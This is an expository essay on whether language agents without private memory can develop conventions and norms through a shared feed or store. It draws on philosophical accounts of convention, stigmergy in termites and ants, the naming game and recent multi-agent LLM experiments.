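# Can memoryless language agents develop collective norms through a shared environment alone?

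## What counts as memory, a shared environment and a norm

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do next, such as posting a message, editing a file or picking an option. In the simplest arrangement, the program calls the model with the latest posts from a feed that many agents share, then publishes whatever the model writes. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so its own earlier post, if it is still in the feed, looks like any other agent's.

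Groups of people develop customs that nobody designed, such as names for things, rules of conduct and shared stories. They can do this partly because each member remembers what happened before. Researchers who study groups of AI agents don't yet know whether agents that remember nothing can do the same when only a shared feed or store links one call to the next. The question is hard to answer partly because "memory" and "norm" each have several meanings, and partly because the agents are often copies of one model, which agree about many things before they observe each other's behaviour.

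### Where information can persist

The context window is all the text a language model receives for one call. What the model writes depends only on that text, the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and chance in the choice of words.

Information can last from one call to the next in three places. The weights hold what the model learned in training, and every copy of the model has the same weights. Private memory is a history or set of notes that the program shows to only one agent. A shared record is anything persistent that many agents can read and change. A memoryless agent lacks only private memory. It still has its weights and its standing prompt (the fixed instructions that open every call), and it can still read the shared record.

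Published experiments differ more on this point than you would expect from their labels. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) reprints the prompt of an experiment in which paired agents try to pick the same word. The program gives each agent a list of the rounds it has already played, with both players' choices and payoffs, so those agents have private memory. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), agents described as memoryless saw a list of every other agent's current opinion but not their own.

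Other designs sit in between. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), agents start each cycle with a two-sentence system prompt, some tools and the cycle number. But each agent also has an inbox whose messages last from cycle to cycle. The inbox is a borderline case because other agents write the messages but only one agent sees them. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), an agent sees its own earlier steps within a task of at most 20 steps, so it has private memory for as long as the task lasts.

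One might object that a feed is itself a memory, stored outside the agents. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, formalize this idea for single agents that learn by trial and error. They call an observation an artifact when seeing it guarantees that some different observation came earlier. For instance, a reader who sees a folded page corner can tell that the page was once unfolded and that they stopped there. They prove that a history containing an artifact can omit at least one observation without losing information about what comes next. In one of their experiments, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action, learning in a grid where the shortest path was visible, collected more reward than an agent with 64 weights per action and no visible path. These agents are not language models, and their weights change as they learn, so the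 result does not show that a feed can preserve a custom. It does support the narrower point that a group of memoryless agents with a shared record has a memory outside its individual members.

### Four kinds of shared record

Stigmergy is coordination in which the trace left by one action prompts the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as media for stigmergy among language agents. Sorting these media by what an agent can learn from them helps in studying conventions.

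A feed keeps posts in some order, usually with their authors' names, and each agent sees part of it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, works this way. In a text store, agents write, overwrite or add to entries under named keys. In Jones and Hauert's store, letters in old entries also turn to noise, and the program deletes entries after about 16 cycles. A list of everyone's current choices, like the one De Marzo and colleagues used, keeps no history, because each new choice replaces the old one. Artefacts are things that agents use or copy. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a study by Pal, Wang and Buehler in which agents in a simulated world used devices built by earlier agents as blueprints.

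A list of choices shows how common each option is now, which is enough for an agent to follow the majority. Unlike a feed, it can't record praise or blame. With artefacts, agents may copy a device only because it works better than the others, in which case its spread doesn't reflect a convention.

### Conventions

The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* appeared in 1969. Lewis started from coordination problems. Two people want to have dinner together, either of two restaurants would do, and all that matters is that they choose the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the definition in full. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when:

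- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that all but one at least do;
- everyone would prefer that all conform to some rival regularity, provided that all but one at least conformed to that.

Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example of a convention. It is arbitrary, as the last item in the list requires, because driving on the left would have worked just as well.

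Taken literally, the definition requires a language model to have preferences and layers of knowledge about other agents' knowledge. Tyler Burge's 1975 amendment makes it easier to apply. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, Burge argued, because it came about by historical accident and they could have learned another with similar effort. On this view, arbitrariness depends on the situation, not on what anyone thinks about it, so an experimenter can check it by running the group again, without settling what a model believes. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses a similar notion for populations of language models, namely the outcome that everyone expects where two or more equivalent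 actions are possible. A convention can then be defined as a regularity that agents follow because others do, where a different one would have served as well. Some philosophers add that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely an outcome was to emerge, which suits language models because their options are seldom perfectly equal.

### Norms, and what an expectation could be

A norm is a rule of conduct upheld by expectations about what others do and approve of. The most detailed account is Cristina Bicchieri's, which is based on conditional preferences and appears in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to follow it and, in some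 cases, may punish them if they do not (normative expectations). *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes the first kind of expectation as a belief that people will do something and the second as a belief about what people think ought to happen.

A norm requires more than a convention because it governs situations in which people's interests partly conflict. Someone cutting a cake may want the largest slice but cut it evenly because others do so and would think badly of anyone who did not. By contrast, a driver needs no sense of duty to keep to the right, because the alternative is a collision. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see others conform come to expect it and resent exceptions. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that rational agents could keep up a convention without ever regarding it as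 binding.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a norm exists. People brush their teeth every morning whatever their neighbours do, so toothbrushing is a widespread habit but not a norm. A feed full of courteous posts is likewise weak evidence of a norm of courtesy, since each agent might be just as courteous on an empty feed. Conversely, a norm can exist even when people avoid the situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites a report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who took the norm of returning favours seriously and mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt.

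Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which show themselves when circumstances change. A person who tells the truth out of habit may never have thought about what they would do if everyone else lied, but the answer would show whether their honesty depended on other people's. An experimenter can test whether a language model has expectations in this sense by editing its context window. The experimenter shows the agent that 45 of 50 others use a certain greeting, then that only 5 do. If the agent's own greeting changes, it has something that works like an empirical expectation. To look for a normative expectation, the experimenter holds the number of users fixed and adds or removes posts that rebuke agents for leaving the greeting out. The model doesn't need to feel obligation for this test to work, but the record must contain the evidence. Bicchieri's people form their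 empirical expectations by watching others over a long time, and a memoryless agent can do that only if it can still read what others did in the past.

### Jargon and shared narrative

Two looser kinds of custom also matter. One is jargon, which consists of words or phrases that a group coins or gives a special meaning and keeps using. In one of Jones and Hauert's ten long runs, the agents kept writing of a "Ghost-Orchard", a term that appeared in none of the other nine. Burgess (2026) points out in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that a small vocabulary can give a word a very precise meaning but lets its users say little.

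A shared narrative is a story, world or set of characters that several agents adopt and continue. In most of Jones and Hauert's runs, agents began by adding much of their text to common entries, under keys such as "shared_story". In one run, the names Aetheria, Lyra and Kael were among the most frequent terms. These recurring names suggest a shared narrative, though they are clearer evidence of shared characters than of a shared plot.

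### Three tests

A norm should be **arbitrary**, meaning that independent groups starting under the same conditions should settle on different outcomes. If twenty groups of the same agents all arrive at the same word, the cause is probably something they had in common beforehand. Jones and Hauert apply a rough form of this test by setting aside every term that occurs in more than one run as a possible product of training. This filter can miss words that come from training, because a word that a model produces on its own in one run out of twenty will usually occur only once in a sample of ten runs, if it occurs at all.

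**Persistence.** The pattern should outlast any single agent or record entry. In Jones and Hauert's system, an agent lasts one cycle and an entry lasts about 16, so they looked for terms that spanned at least 20 cycles and occurred at least ten times, with no gap of more than ten cycles. The limit on gaps is meant to separate continual use from rediscovery, but it can't do so completely, because a word that every new agent tends to use on its own would also appear cycle after cycle.

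**Dependence on the record.** The pattern should vanish or change when an experimenter removes the record, hides it or swaps it for another. Abrahamsson and colleagues tested this with two agents that each held half of an arithmetic problem and needed the other's half to finish. With a shared store, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another. When each agent had a private store behind an identical interface, the number fell to 0 in both. The problem had only one right answer, so the agents had coordinated without forming a convention. For conventions, swapping the record is more informative than removing it. If newcomers who read one group's record adopt that group's word, and newcomers who read another group's record adopt the other word, then the pattern depends on the record's content.

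### Why agreement between copies proves little

A prior is what a model tends to produce when it has seen no other agent's behaviour. Suppose fifty copies of one model must each answer "yes" or "no" without seeing the others' answers. If each copy says "yes" with probability 0.99, all fifty will say "yes" in about 60% of groups (0.99 to the power of 50 is 0.605). At 0.999, the figure is 95%. Someone who saw only the unanimous tally might well call it a convention, though the agents exchanged no information. If each copy instead picked between two labels with equal probability, the chance of all fifty agreeing would be less than one in a hundred trillion, so unanimity would need an explanation other than the prior.

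The words in this example come from a study by De Marzo and colleagues, who found that language models strongly favour "yes" over "no" but only mildly favour one of the letters "k" and "z" over the other. Swapping the two names at random between updates cancelled the mild bias, but it failed for "yes" and "no", where agents did not reliably join even a unanimous group.

To measure how far such agreement goes, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models open questions such as "name any city in the world", 50 times per question, with no shared context and no reason to match. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, against 14% for two people. When the prompt offered a reward for matching an unseen partner, agreement between copies rose to 72%, again with no communication. The number 1 made up 5.8% of the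 models' answers when they only had to name a positive number, and 78.8% when they had to match. A model's prior therefore includes how it responds to being told to coordinate, as well as the answers it gives by default. A fair baseline for any group experiment has to use the same instructions with the record removed.

Barrie and Törnberg go further, arguing that models have been trained on the research on conventions and may reproduce its findings. They described the word-matching game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that such knowledge does not determine which of several equivalent words will win, and that all the models they questioned thought the game had two players rather than a population. Their reply is convincing about the choice of word, but it leaves open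 how much of the models' readiness to conform comes from training. The same question arises with people, who also bring habits of conformity to any new group.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also report that some words won more often than others in their populations, even though agents tested alone showed no preference between them. They call this collective bias. It complicates the test of arbitrariness because uneven outcomes across groups may come from the interaction itself. Comparing those outcomes with what the same agents choose alone shows whether they do.

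## How traces coordinate insects that do not remember

Biologists faced a version of this problem with termites, which build large, intricate nests even though each worker seems to work as if it were alone. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes two early explanations. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler treated an insect colony as an organism with its own laws, but had no way to discover them. The French biologist Etienne Rabaud held that each insect only responds to its surroundings, so collective work is just many individual jobs done side by side, but this did not explain why the jobs fit together.

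### Grassé's termites

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé described a mechanism for this coordination in 1959, after studying how termites rebuild their nests. Workers carry pellets of soil soaked in pheromone, a chemical that other termites can detect. At first they drop the pellets more or less at random. A heap that happens to grow large gives off more pheromone, attracts more workers and so receives more pellets, until it becomes a pillar. The heap prompts a worker to add a pellet, and the enlarged heap prompts the next worker, or the same one again. Grassé named this stigmergy, from the Greek words for sting and work, and defined it as the "stimulation of workers by the performance they have achieved".

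Termite pillars appear only if there are enough builders. When there are too few, the pheromone fades between visits and the pellets stay scattered. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues point out in *Self-organization in social insects* (1997) that building can become coordinated as the group grows, without any termite changing its behaviour.

A 1978 experiment on a solitary wasp shows that an insect may need to know very little about its own past work. The wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, and each finished stage is the stimulus for the next. Just after the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the funnel's neck. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. The new hole looked like the one that normally starts construction, and the wasp responded to it the same way. Theraulaz and Bonabeau conclude that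 if a wasp can't tell its own work from another's, two wasps could in principle complete the same nest. A memoryless language agent is in a similar position when it reads its own old posts.

Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, defines stigmergy without reference to insects and says that traces let agents do tasks in the right order without planning, control or direct contact. The definition covers a half-finished document as well as a heap of mud, but it is too broad to show which traces could support a convention.

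### Work, markers and kinds of response

Some traces are part of the work itself, like the cells of a wasp's comb. Others are markers, like an ant's pheromone trail, which is part of neither the nest nor the food, and a termite's pellet is both. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) makes a similar distinction for software modelled on ants. In some programs the agents read a variable that exists only to guide them, while in others they read part of the solution, so changing it alters both the guidance and the result. Among language agents, a shared draft is part of the work and an "in progress" tag is a marker.

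This difference affects how to interpret agreement. An agent may continue a draft in the same language because mixing languages would make the draft useless, but it has less reason to copy an arbitrary tag beyond the fact that others use it.

Theraulaz and Bonabeau also distinguish two kinds of response. In quantitative stigmergy, stimuli differ only in amount, and a larger amount makes the response more likely. In qualitative stigmergy, different configurations trigger different actions. Paper wasps, for example, are about ten times as likely to add a cell where three walls already stand as where only two do. Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated memoryless builders that matched the bricks around them against a table of rules. The comb came out lobed and indented when the builders filled every suitable site they met, but round, like a natural one, when they used the probabilities measured in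 real colonies. With two types of brick and between 12 and 39 rules, similar builders produced structures resembling the nests of several kinds of wasp.

These simulated builders share a record and make something recognisable together, but they have no convention, because their rules largely determine what they build. Similarly, a termite queen gives off a pheromone that thins out with distance, and workers build her chamber where the concentration falls within a certain range, so the walls follow the outline of her body. Bonabeau and colleagues call this kind of pre-existing guide a template. Building from a template needs no critical number of workers and doesn't lead to different outcomes in different groups. A prior shared by copies of a language model has much the same effect.

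Quantitative stigmergy can produce arbitrary outcomes because it amplifies small accidents. Termites could have built a pillar elsewhere if they had dropped a few early pellets in different places.

### Two equal branches

The double-bridge experiment shows this amplification with only two options. In *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, Deneubourg, Aron, Goss and colleagues (1990) connected a nest to a food source by a bridge that split into two equally long branches. Neither branch had pheromone on it at first, so the first ants chose at random, and by chance a few more took one branch. Argentine ants lay pheromone as they walk in both directions, so that branch soon carried slightly more of it. Later ants were therefore more likely to choose that branch, and their own marks increased the difference. Before long, nearly all the traffic was on that branch.

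The winning branch varied from run to run. *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants* (von Thienen, 2016) reproduces the results of *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and colleagues, 1989). In 10 of 26 experiments with equal branches, more than 80% of the ants took one branch, and in another 13, more than 80% took the other. A split this uneven would almost never occur if 500 ants had each tossed a fair coin. If the ants had shared a strong preference for one side, that side should have won nearly every time.

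When one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80% of the ants took the shorter one in 13 of 14 experiments. The first ants to get back to the nest were those that had used the short branch both ways, so that branch had more pheromone early on. But when the experimenters added the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, the colony stayed on the long branch because its trail was already too strong for a few ants on the short branch to overcome.

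Individual memory can free a colony from such a trap. Bonabeau and colleagues report that ants of another species, *Lasius niger*, often turn back midway along the long branch because they notice they are heading almost at right angles to their goal, so their colonies do switch to the short branch. The Argentine ants could settle on a route without that kind of memory, but they were worse at abandoning a bad one.

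### The choice rule

Deneubourg and colleagues described the choice at the fork with a formula:

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

P(A) is the probability that the next ant takes branch A. On the right, A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, measured by the number of ants that have passed along each. The constant k sets how much pheromone it takes to make the choice differ from chance, and n sets how sharply ants respond to a difference between the branches. The researchers used k = 20 and n = 2 to reproduce the experiments.

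Suppose ten ants have used A and none has used B. The next ant takes A with probability 30² / (30² + 20²) = 900 / 1,300, or 0.69. After 100 passages on A and 20 on B, the probability is 120² / (120² + 40²) = 14,400 / 16,000, or 0.90. A then has 83% of the marks but attracts 90% of new ants, so its share keeps rising.

This result depends on the exponent. With n = 1, the same 100 and 20 passages give 120 / 160, or 0.75. That is less than A's 83% share of the marks, so A's share would tend to fall towards a half. Under the formula, a small lead grows as a share of the total only when the two branches together hold more than 2k / (n − 1) marks, which is 40 when k = 20 and n = 2.

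These values fit the behavior of colonies better than that of individual ants. Von Thienen measured how Argentine ants chose between trails of known concentration and found an exponent of only 1.06. Even in the original simulations, with k and n chosen to fit, more than 80% of ants took the short branch in only about 66% of runs, compared with 93% of the real experiments.

*Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* (Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2012) suggests how a steep response at the fork could come from a gentler one in each ant. Perna and colleagues analysed about 600,000 tracked movements of ants exploring an empty arena. An ant's turning angle was proportional to the difference between the pheromone on its left and right, divided by their sum. The ants responded to the pheromone within about a centimetre in front of them and didn't add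 up what they had sensed over time. Simulated ants that followed this proportional rule still formed trails. Perna and colleagues also showed mathematically that random error in an ant's direction turns the proportional rule into an S-shaped choice like the one in the formula. So one can't infer an individual's response function directly from its group's behaviour.

Real ants have memories, and von Thienen found that memory of a route changed how they responded to pheromone. But trail-following doesn't require memory, so it still supports the case for coordination without private memory.

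### What evaporation adds

Evaporation limits how much pheromone a trail can hold, so the outcome depends on traffic. Suppose a mark lasts ten minutes on average and three ants cross the bridge each minute. The branches then hold about 30 marks in total, which is below the threshold of 40, so any lead that one branch gains by chance fades. At six ants a minute, they hold about 60 marks, and an even split is no longer stable. If we treat the traffic as a steady flow, then by the formula, about 87% of the marks end up on one branch.

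Experiments show a similar transition. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes a version of the bridge whose branches lead to different food sources. As the flow of ants increases, the colony first chooses at random, then uses a single trail, and then uses two once the food sources become crowded. Bonabeau and colleagues add that maintaining a stable trail takes more ants when the pheromone evaporates faster.

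Evaporation also removes old information. Dorigo and colleagues explain why this is useful in Ant System, a program that looks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Its artificial ants mark the links they have used, leaving more on shorter tours, and the program then removes a fixed fraction of every mark. In their tests the best fraction was one half. The first tours are mostly random, so their marks are a poor guide to which links are good, and the program performed poorly if it kept them. If marks evaporate too fast, though, a small group can't renew them quickly enough to coordinate. A text store whose entries decay has the same trade-off.

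The loss of old marks isn't enough to end a custom that agents keep renewing. The Argentine ants stuck on the long branch laid fresh pheromone on it with every trip. A trail renewed this way can last much longer than any of its marks, and a convention needs that kind of persistence.

### How little an individual needs

Some objects far simpler than insects also coordinate through traces. In *Environmental Memory Boosts Group Formation of Clueless Individuals*, Dias, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) worked with silica spheres about five thousandths of a millimetre across. Each had carbon coating one half, and laser light made it move through the surrounding liquid. The spheres could neither signal nor process information. The researchers scattered them among plain spheres of the same size, which only drifted.

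A moving sphere pushed open a path, and others nearby tended to enter it before it closed because it offered less resistance. They caught up with the first sphere and formed a cluster. After 25 minutes, clusters were largest at intermediate obstacle density, because nothing held a path open without obstacles and the spheres could hardly move when there were too many. In a simulation, cluster size no longer peaked at intermediate density when the researchers removed the force that turned moving spheres away from obstacles. So even these spheres had to respond to the trace consistently. The clusters are an example of coordination without memory, but not of convention, because the spheres had no equivalent options to agree on.

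Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reaches a less favourable conclusion about memoryless agents. In the simulation, seven agents searched for food on a 15-by-15 grid. Some could store personal memories of food, danger, other agents and places explored, and some could leave fading traces of the same four kinds. Khushiyant ran each combination 50 times and scored it mainly on food.

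| What the agents had | Food per agent | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and traces | 110.2 | 1,654 |
| Memory only | 104.2 | 1,564 |
| Random movement | 74.4 | 1,117 |
| Neither memory nor traces | 61.7 | 927 |
| Traces only | 60.6 | 910 |

Memory alone raised the score by 69% over having neither memory nor traces, while traces alone made no significant difference and did worse than random movement. Khushiyant infers that agents need memory to interpret traces, and suggests that agents without it follow outdated signals to places where the food has run out.

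The design may have produced part of this result. In the paper's equations, a trace only multiplies the strength of a memory the agent already holds, so it has no effect on an agent without memories. An ant, by contrast, turns towards pheromone directly. The task also rewards finding food, which an agent can do well from its own experience without agreeing with others, whereas on a bridge with two equal branches the result of interest is whether the ants settle on the same branch.

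Khushiyant also reports that traces overtake memory when agents are crowded together. With 625 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, agents with only traces scored 104 and agents with memory scored 77. But these scores can't come from the formula behind the table above, which gives 15 points per unit of food. The agents with only traces gathered 19.7 units each, which would be worth 296 points, not 104. The agents with memory gathered 22.6 units each. They gathered more food in every such comparison in the paper, so the claimed reversal depends on how Khushiyant scored the agents.

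On the small grid, memory's advantage in food shrank as the number of agents grew, from 52.4 against 29.2 with 11 agents to 16.9 against 14.9 with 56. This is consistent with traces becoming more useful as more agents maintain them, but the simulation doesn't show that traces can replace memory in a search for food.

### What carries over to conventions

An ant trail meets the three tests for a convention fairly well. The winning branch is arbitrary when the branches are equal. The trail outlasts any particular ant and sometimes remains after ants stop using it. Von Thienen describes a mushroom-eating ant from South-East Asia, *Euprenolepis procera*, that returns to abandoned trails when mushrooms grow back, probably guided by long-lasting pheromone. The ants' choice also depends on the pheromone record, since an experimenter can draw them to one side of a fork by putting more pheromone there.

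Language agents differ from these insects mainly in their starting point. The bridge gave neither branch an advantage, so the formula uses the same k for both, but language models rarely start without a preference. Suppose k is 30 for option A and 20 for option B. The first agent, with an empty record, picks A with probability 0.69, the same probability that ten earlier passages produced on the symmetrical bridge. Someone who saw only that choice couldn't tell whether it reflected a prior preference or the traces of earlier choices.

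A trail is also far from being a norm. An ant has something like an empirical expectation, since its choice changes with the evidence of what others did, but it has nothing like a normative one. More pheromone on branch A means that more ants took it or that they marked it more heavily, but no amount can mean that ants ought to take it. The trail does not penalise an ant that takes the other branch, and that ant's mark makes the branch slightly more attractive to the next one.

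### From trace to message

Posts in a feed can express approval and blame, but only if agents write them. The cognitive scientists Luca Tummolini and Cristiano Castelfranchi have studied how a trace can start as a by-product of action and come to act as a message. In *Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination*, Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi (2009) note that scholars sometimes class stigmergy as coordination and sometimes as communication. They argue that it can be either, and use simulations to show the transition from one to the other.

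At first, each simulated agent looks for resources on its own. Next, agents adjust to the traces of what others have done, although nobody left those traces for them. Tummolini and colleagues call this stigmergic self-adjustment, and at this stage the trace is only a sign. In the last stage, an agent acts partly to tell others what resources a risky environment contains, so the trace becomes a signal and the agents are communicating.

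Footprints in snow illustrate the difference between a trace left unintentionally and one left as a signal. Someone crossing a frozen field leaves prints without meaning to, and a second person follows them because the going is easier. A third, who knows that people follow prints, walks around thin ice to leave a safe path for others. These prints look like the first ones, but they were made to guide people. Tummolini and Castelfranchi (2007) observe in *Trace Signals* that such signals need no special channel or code, although they limit what kinds of message agents can send.

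A file that a language agent saves to finish a task is a sign of what the agent did. If the agent also arranges the file so that later agents will copy its format, the file becomes a signal. A memoryless agent can't remember that others copied its earlier files, so its reason for signalling has to come from its training, its standing prompt or the record it is reading. A feed in which agents visibly answer one another could provide such a reason. Because posts in a feed are made of language, they can also convey more than footprints or pheromone. From a posted rebuke, a later reader can learn both what an agent did and that another agent disapproved.

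## The naming game: conventions built from private memory

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to use the same word for a thing. Each agent keeps a private list of words from earlier meetings and has no shared record to read, such as a feed or the trail that stores an ant colony's choice. The game is used to study how a convention can form with nobody in charge, and its rules are simple enough for researchers to see exactly what the private lists contribute.

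### Steels's original game

The computer scientist Luc Steels devised the game in the 1990s. In *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary*, Steels (1995) simulated five agents on a grid. The agents started without any words and needed names for one another and for six spatial relations, such as "front" and "left". In each conversation, one agent tried to direct another's attention to some member of the group, sometimes by pointing first. Agents tracked how well each word had worked and were more likely to change words that had done worse.

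After 200 conversations, the agents were using four different words for one member of the group. After 500, all five called another member "TI", and after about 1,000 they agreed on nearly everything. Steels then added a sixth agent, which picked up most of the vocabulary within 300 conversations. Words a newcomer makes up tend to die out, because the others don't understand them. Steels compared the process to how an ant path forms.

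### The minimal game

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, stripped the game down to see how little an agent needs. Their agents don't track how well a word has worked. In the simplest case there is only one object to name, and every list starts empty. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer, and they follow these rules:

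1. The speaker says a word chosen at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a new word and keeps it.
2. If the hearer's list contains that word, the encounter is a success, and both agents delete all their other words.
3. If the hearer's list doesn't contain the word, the encounter is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

The model assumes that both agents can tell which object the word refers to. After a failure, for example, the speaker might point at the object.

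Here is a game of four agents, with every list as it stands after each encounter:

| Encounter | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 says "dax" to 2 | Failure | dax | dax | empty | empty |
| 3 says "wug" to 4 | Failure | dax | dax | wug | wug |
| 2 says "dax" to 3 | Failure | dax | dax | wug, dax | wug |
| 4 says "wug" to 1 | Failure | dax, wug | dax | wug, dax | wug |
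| 3 says "wug" to 1 | Success | wug | dax | wug | wug |
| 1 says "wug" to 2 | Failure | wug | dax, wug | wug | wug |
| 2 says "wug" to 4 | Success | wug | wug | wug | wug |

After four encounters, each of the two words is on three lists. Agent 3 then happens to say "wug". It could just as easily have said "dax", which agent 1 also knew, and then agents 1, 2 and 3 would all have been left with only "dax". Once all four lists contain the same single word, the lists can't change, because no agent has another word to say or any reason to invent one.

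### From many words to one

Larger groups go through the same stages. An agent invents a word only if it is the speaker in its first encounter, which happens half the time, so 1,000 agents invent about 500 words. After that, the number of different words stays level for a while, but the lists keep growing because each failure copies a word onto another list. Eventually agents share enough words for successes to become common, and each success can delete many words at once. The competing words then quickly disappear until only one is left.

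A rough calculation by Baronchelli and colleagues explains how long the lists get. Suppose there are N agents, N/2 different words and k words on each list. The chance that the hearer knows the speaker's word is about k divided by N/2, or 2k/N. A failure adds one word to the total, and a success removes about 2k. When the total is at its peak, gains and losses balance:

1 − 2k/N = (2k/N) × 2k

For large N, this gives k ≈ √N / 2, or about 16 words per agent in a group of 1,000. This number is approximate because the calculation treats the lists as unrelated random samples. Simulations confirm, however, that peak memory per agent grows as the square root of N.

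The number of encounters N agents need to reach agreement grows as N^1.5. A group 100 times larger therefore needs 1,000 times as many encounters, or ten times as many per agent, and its agents' word lists become ten times as long. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, report a run with 10,000 agents in which the total number of words peaked after 620,000 encounters and the agents reached agreement after 1.3 million, or about 260 per agent.

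The duration of the final collapse grows only as N^1.25, so the collapse takes up a smaller share of the run in larger groups. In a group 10,000 times larger, that share is a tenth as large. An experiment stopped early could therefore show almost no agreement even if the group was on its way to a convention.

Baronchelli and colleagues also prove that the group always agrees eventually. From any state, one agent could speak twice to each of the others, using the same word every time. After those 2(N − 1) encounters, everyone would have only that word. This sequence is very unlikely, but its probability p is above zero. The chance that the group still hasn't agreed after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

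These results assume that any agent can meet any other. In *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017), the lists stop growing with the size of the group if each agent has a fixed number of neighbours, but agreement can take far longer. When agents in a line meet only those nearby, the number of encounters needed to agree grows as N^3, because neighbourhoods settle on different words and then compete at their borders. A few long-distance links reduce the exponent to about 1.4.

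### How the tie breaks

The rules treat every word alike, yet the group ends up with just one. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels analysed it with two words, A and B. Let a be the fraction of agents with only A, b the fraction with only B, and m the fraction with both. In a large group:

da/dt = −ab + m² + am

db/dt = −ab + m² + bm

The term −ab covers meetings between agents that have only A and agents that have only B, which leave the hearer with both words. The term m² covers successes between two agents that both know A and B. The last term is the net effect of meetings between agents with one word and agents with two. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

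d(a − b)/dt = m(a − b)

So whichever word is ahead tends to extend its lead, and faster when more agents have both words. If A and B start level, one gets ahead by chance, and which one wins varies from run to run.

In 100,000 simulated games with 1,000 agents, Baronchelli and colleagues found that words invented early became the group's shared word much more often than later ones. Chance decides which agents speak first, so this advantage doesn't reflect any preference among them. Groups also reached agreement when every agent started with a different word, which removed the head start.

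The minimal game therefore passes the test of arbitrariness by design, because its agents have no prior.

### Overturning a settled word

*The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) points out that most models treat consensus as permanent, whereas real customs can change quickly. One way to model such a change is to add a committed minority, agents that always use the same word whatever the others do. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues gave these agents word A and everyone else only word B.

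An ordinary agent that hears A adds it to its list. To switch completely, it must then succeed with A before it succeeds with B, which would delete A. When the minority is small, most meetings are with users of B, so the agent usually returns to B alone. But each agent that switches helps to spread A, and above a certain size the minority starts a cascade.

In a large group where anyone can meet anyone, the threshold is about 9.8% of all agents. About 65% of the population still has only B just below the threshold, but B disappears just above it. Small groups can abandon B by chance even when the minority is below the threshold, but the waiting time grows exponentially with group size. Above the threshold, the waiting time grows only logarithmically.

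The threshold also depends on how often the committed agents speak. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a committed minority of especially communicative agents could be about a tenth the size of a randomly chosen one and still have the same effect.

### The game with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested the model with people recruited online, mainly in groups of 24, 48 and 96. Players saw a picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. Partners each earned 50 cents if they typed the same name and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. Players then saw their partner's answer and moved on to another randomly chosen partner. They didn't know how many people were playing, and they earned nothing extra if the whole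 group agreed.

When anyone could meet anyone, every group settled on one name. In the groups of 24, the leading name had spread to more than 60% of players by round 12 and to all of them by round 22. When each player had only four possible partners, clusters of players settled on different names, and no name reached more than 45% of a group during the experiment. Simulations suggest that these groups needed more time than the roughly 30 rounds the experiments lasted. With 48 agents, agreement took about 180 rounds when the links were random and more than 1,000 when agents met only their nearest neighbours.

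People come to the game with favourite names, much as language models come with priors, but Centola and Baronchelli give two reasons to doubt that groups simply settled on a name that was already popular. Players suggested more names than there were people in the group, including 120 in the group of 96. The pattern was also the same when players chose from ten popular names, shown to each player in a different random order. This second check involved only one freely mixing group, so it is weaker evidence than the main trials.

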